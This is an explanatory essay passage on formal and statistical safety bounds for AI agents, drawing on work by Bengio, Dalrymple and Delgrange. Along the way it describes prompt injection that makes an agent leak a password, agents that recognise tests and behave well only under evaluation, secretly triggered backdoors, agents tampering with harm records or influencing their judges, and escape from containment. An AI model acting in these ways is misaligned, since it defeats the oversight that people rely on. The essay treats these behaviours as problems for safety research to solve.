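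The theorem depends on a limit to how far the true theory's posterior probability can fall. If the theory's prior probability is P, the probability that its posterior ever falls below δP is at most δ, however long the system runs. Suppose we rank the theories by posterior probability and keep each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. If α is less than δP, the true theory stays on this shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − δ. While it is on the shortlist, the true probability of harm is no higher than the highest probability of harm given by any shortlisted theory, at every moment and for every action.

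The data don't have to be independent, because each theory predicts the whole sequence of observations, including the effects of the agent's own actions. The demanding assumption is that one of the listed theories is exactly true and has a prior above zero. Engineers also need a lower bound on that prior to choose α.

Suppose three theories of the drone's flight started out equally likely and now stand as follows:

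| Theory | Posterior probability | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 90% | 0.01 |
| Breezy | 9% | 0.05 |
| Stormy | 1% | 0.5 |

Engineers who draw theories from the posterior and count violations of the 0.1 threshold are estimating how much belief lies on dangerous theories. Here that is 1%, because only the stormy theory exceeds the threshold. The cautious rule instead uses the crash probability of the worst theory on the shortlist. With α = 0.005, the shortlist contains all three theories, and the bound on the crash probability is 0.5, which holds with probability at least 98.5%. With α = 0.05, the stormy theory drops out and the bound falls to 0.05, but the guaranteed probability that the bound holds also falls, to 85%.

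For independent data, Bengio and colleagues prove that a simpler rule works given enough data. It uses only the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. Here that is the calm theory, which gives a bound of 0.01. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, so this bound could be far too low if the stormy theory is true.

Sampling can support a cautious bound, but it takes many draws. If the true theory's prior is 1/1,024, its posterior stays above about 0.00005 with probability 95% (δ = 5%). If the action is unsafe, 283,000 independent draws from the posterior would almost certainly include a theory that makes it unsafe (the probability of missing all such theories is at most β = 10⁻⁶). For a true theory with a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the same argument takes more than 10³² draws. Bengio and colleagues suggest using neural networks to search for cautious theories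 instead.

The experiments tested the guardrails in a simulated game with ten actions, whose rewards depended on an unknown string of ten bits. All 1,024 possible strings were equally likely at the start. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game, so the agent's goal conflicted with its safety. Each setting was run for 10,000 games. With a small α, the guardrail blocked nearly every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the probability of harm over all theories.

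The theorem gives a guarantee in this game only if α is below 1/1,024, which is at the overcautious end of the range. For larger values, the bound was still high enough more often than the theorem's stated rate, but mainly on fairly safe actions. For actions with a 50% chance of an explosion, it was usually too low. A guardrail can therefore have a good average record and still fail on dangerous actions.

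### World models that the agent keeps revising

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes a research agenda for agents that keep learning after deployment, based on general-purpose world models that carry estimates of their own reliability. The agenda's four components are rewards derived from formal specifications, verification throughout learning, continual measurement of the world model's errors, and a language model that writes new world models when the agent meets something unfamiliar. The language model would write these as programs that a model checker such as Storm can analyse.

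One route Delgrange suggests is to keep every world model that is consistent with the data, and to accept a new policy only if it provably improves on the old one in all of them. This too is stricter than a scenario bound, because it allows no exceptions. But the new policy only has to improve on the old one, so if a robot collides on 10% of shifts, a new policy that collides on 9% could pass. Delgrange acknowledges that existing methods of this kind need a lot of data and don't scale to general environments.

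Judging whether the language model's programs match the real environment depends on the error measurements. He notes that current estimates often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored environment.

### Where the worlds would come from

A scenario bound requires sampled environments, and for a software agent the nearest equivalent of the drone's weather records is a log of past tasks. A developer could draw 1,375 tasks at random from the log and run the agent on copies of them. If the agent passed every one, the developer could state with β = 10⁻⁶ that its risk on such tasks is at most 1%. However, each copy needs a model of everything the agent might interact with, including websites, colleagues and other agents, and a learned model would introduce the generator errors described in the previous section. The log also lacks the tasks that people will give the agent only once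 it is more capable.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible human behaviours, without assigning them probabilities, and requiring the agent to be safe for all of them. Engineers can combine this with sampling by drawing a workplace at random and then assuming the people in it behave in the worst way the set allows. Then ε bounds the share of workplaces in which some behaviour in the set leads to a violation.

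### Deployment that changes the distribution

The bound fails when deployment changes which environments occur. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of people who start driving more aggressively around driverless cars once they are used to them. Similarly, a million copies of a software agent could change the prices and websites that each copy encounters, and tests of a single copy would miss this. By contrast, a robot that blocks an aisle doesn't invalidate the bound, because its environment model already includes that effect.

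Attackers deliberately change the distribution. Suppose one web page in 10,000 contains text that makes the agent reveal a password. Random testing would put the risk at 0.01%, but an attacker who finds such a page can send it to every user. For those visits the risk is 100%, and the density ratio L between deployment and testing is 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release.

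### Judging harm inside a model

Harm by a software agent is much harder to define than a robot hitting someone, which a simulator can check by comparing positions. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an action causes harm if the outcome is worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose an agent cancels a meeting and its user loses a sale. On a scale from 0 to 1, the outcome scores 0.4, and it would have scored 0.7 if the agent had done nothing. The agent caused harm if the default is 0.5, but not if it is 0.3. Someone therefore has to choose the default for every situation, and the world model has to predict what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

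The developer could use an AI judge instead, but if it detects only half of the violations, the true risk can be twice the stated bound. The agent may also be able to influence the judge. Bengio and colleagues consider a theory in which the harm variable means "someone recorded harm" rather than "harm occurred". The two theories fit the data equally well until the recording fails, so earlier evidence can't distinguish them. They propose keeping both theories on the shortlist and treating tampering with the record as a harm in itself.

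Narrow rules avoid most of this. A program can check whether an agent wrote outside its own folder or made a payment without approval. Those rules are worth certifying, but an agent can obey all of them and still give disastrous advice.

### Behaviour under test

Frontier models already show signs of recognising when they are being evaluated, and an agent that behaved well only during evaluations could pass any number of sampled tests. The danger is smaller when the tests replay real observations that the agent can't tell from live ones. Even then, a planted backdoor may respond only to a secret trigger, which Dalrymple and colleagues note can be cryptographically hard to find.

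The bound also assumes a fixed policy. For a software agent, the policy includes the model, its instructions, its memory and its tools, and changing any of them creates a new policy that the original certificate doesn't cover. Dalrymple observes that users build deployed models into larger programs in far more ways than evaluators can test.

### Risks too small to sample

Suppose copies of an agent carry out a million tasks a day, and society will accept one catastrophe in ten years on average. The risk per task must then be below about one in 3.65 billion. Certifying this with β = 10⁻⁶ takes about 50 billion tasks without a failure, which would cost around $500 million at one cent each. Nobody has officially set such a limit. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists defining harms and acceptable risks first among ten gaps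 in AI regulation.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe how redundancy can help certify smaller risks. If an agent and its backup each fail in one case in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in one case in a million. Certifying each at one in 1,000 takes 13,809 clean models, while certifying the pair directly at one in a million takes 13.8 million. But this reduction depends entirely on assuming independence. To check that the backup works when the agent fails, engineers need 13,809 cases in which the agent fails, and finding those takes about 13.8 million draws.

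### Is the world too complex to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that nobody could model the world accurately enough for such a guarantee, even in principle. One of their replies is that the guarantee can include the model's uncertainty. If the world model is wrong with probability at most 0.1% per step, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality for 100 steps with probability at least 90%, and for 1,000 steps with probability at least 37%. They therefore suggest short deployments, after which the agent must pass verification again or stop. The argument is sound, but someone has to justify the 0.1%, just as someone must choose the radius of an ambiguity set.

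They also argue that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world. This reply is weaker, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover every plan the agent might try. The accurate model might also exist only inside the agent, where its overseers can't read it.

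Their best reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so outsiders can challenge them. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and a proof may make it hard to see how much depends on it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) accordingly treats how well the verified model matches the real system as part of the quality of any formal evidence.

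Another response is to restrict the domain. Dalrymple's criteria for early applications included a solid scientific understanding of the system, adequate measurements of it, and behaviour that isn't too sensitive to starting conditions. Electricity grids and supply chains may qualify. This answers the objection for those systems, but it gives up most of what makes an agent general-purpose. Dalrymple also wanted to train a controller that had verified bounds and outperformed uncertified ones, to refute the claim that provably safe AI could not compete economically. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work meant to do this, so the claim remains largely untested.

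Engineers can also monitor the agent for signs that the world model is wrong and switch to a backup when they appear. If 5% of the situations in deployment are unlike anything in the model, they could add 5 percentage points to the risk without a monitor. If the monitor catches 90% of them in time and the backup is safe, they add at most 0.5 points. As Dalrymple and colleagues note, a moving car can't simply switch off, so the backup needs its own evidence of safety. For a software agent, the monitor has to act before an irreversible step, such as sending a message.

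### A warehouse robot and a software agent

A company that makes delivery robots for warehouses might have detailed logs from 300 sites, drawn at random from its customers. It could train a policy on other data, build a model of each site, and require that the robot never hit a worker who moves within stated speed limits. If the verifier proves this for all 300 sites, the company can state with 99.9% confidence (β = 10⁻³) that at most 2.3% of its customers' sites are unsafe. Such a guarantee is much harder to obtain for an open-ended software agent that has access to email, a browser and a company's files.

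| What the bound needs | Warehouse robot | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds to draw | Logged sites | Logged tasks, but no reliable model of the people and websites involved |
| A stable distribution | Plausible for similar customers, with monitoring | No, because attackers can choose what the agent reads |
| A specification that a program can check | Yes, for collisions | Only for narrow rules |
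| The same behaviour in tests and in use | Engineers can check with paired trials | Uncertain |
| A tolerable risk within reach of sampling | Only with thousands of sites | For everyday errors, but not for catastrophes |

The robot's 2.3% bound still allows about 23 unsafe sites in 1,000 new ones, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 6,905 logged sites. The company can reduce the risk by mapping each new site and running the verifier on it before the robot starts work. If the maps are accurate, the 2.3% then limits how often a site fails this check, just as the bound limited how often the drone operator had to cancel flights.

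The logs also depend on where earlier robots went. In an example from Delgrange, a delivery agent trained mostly in the main corridor finds a shortcut that looks safe only because its world model's training data didn't include the forklifts there. Wang and colleagues point out that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, so the agent may choose the shortcut because of the model's error. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark the shortcut as uncertified. The company could close such routes to the robot until it has data on them.

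The software agent's situation would be more like the robot's if its task were narrower. For example, an agent that only handles refund requests, through a fixed set of tools and with a payment limit, has a log of comparable cases and a specification that a program can check. Customers may still try to trick it, but the payment limit caps each loss.

For an agent that must remain open-ended, engineers can try to prove properties of the software around it. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, among them a crewed helicopter. Containing AI agents is one of the aims of the eight projects ARIA now funds. A proof that an agent can't leave its container would hold whatever the agent had learned and whether or not it recognised that it was being tested.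 The proof would still depend on the hardware, since attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting physical properties of chips. It also wouldn't cover the channels the agent needs for its work, such as the messages it sends to people.
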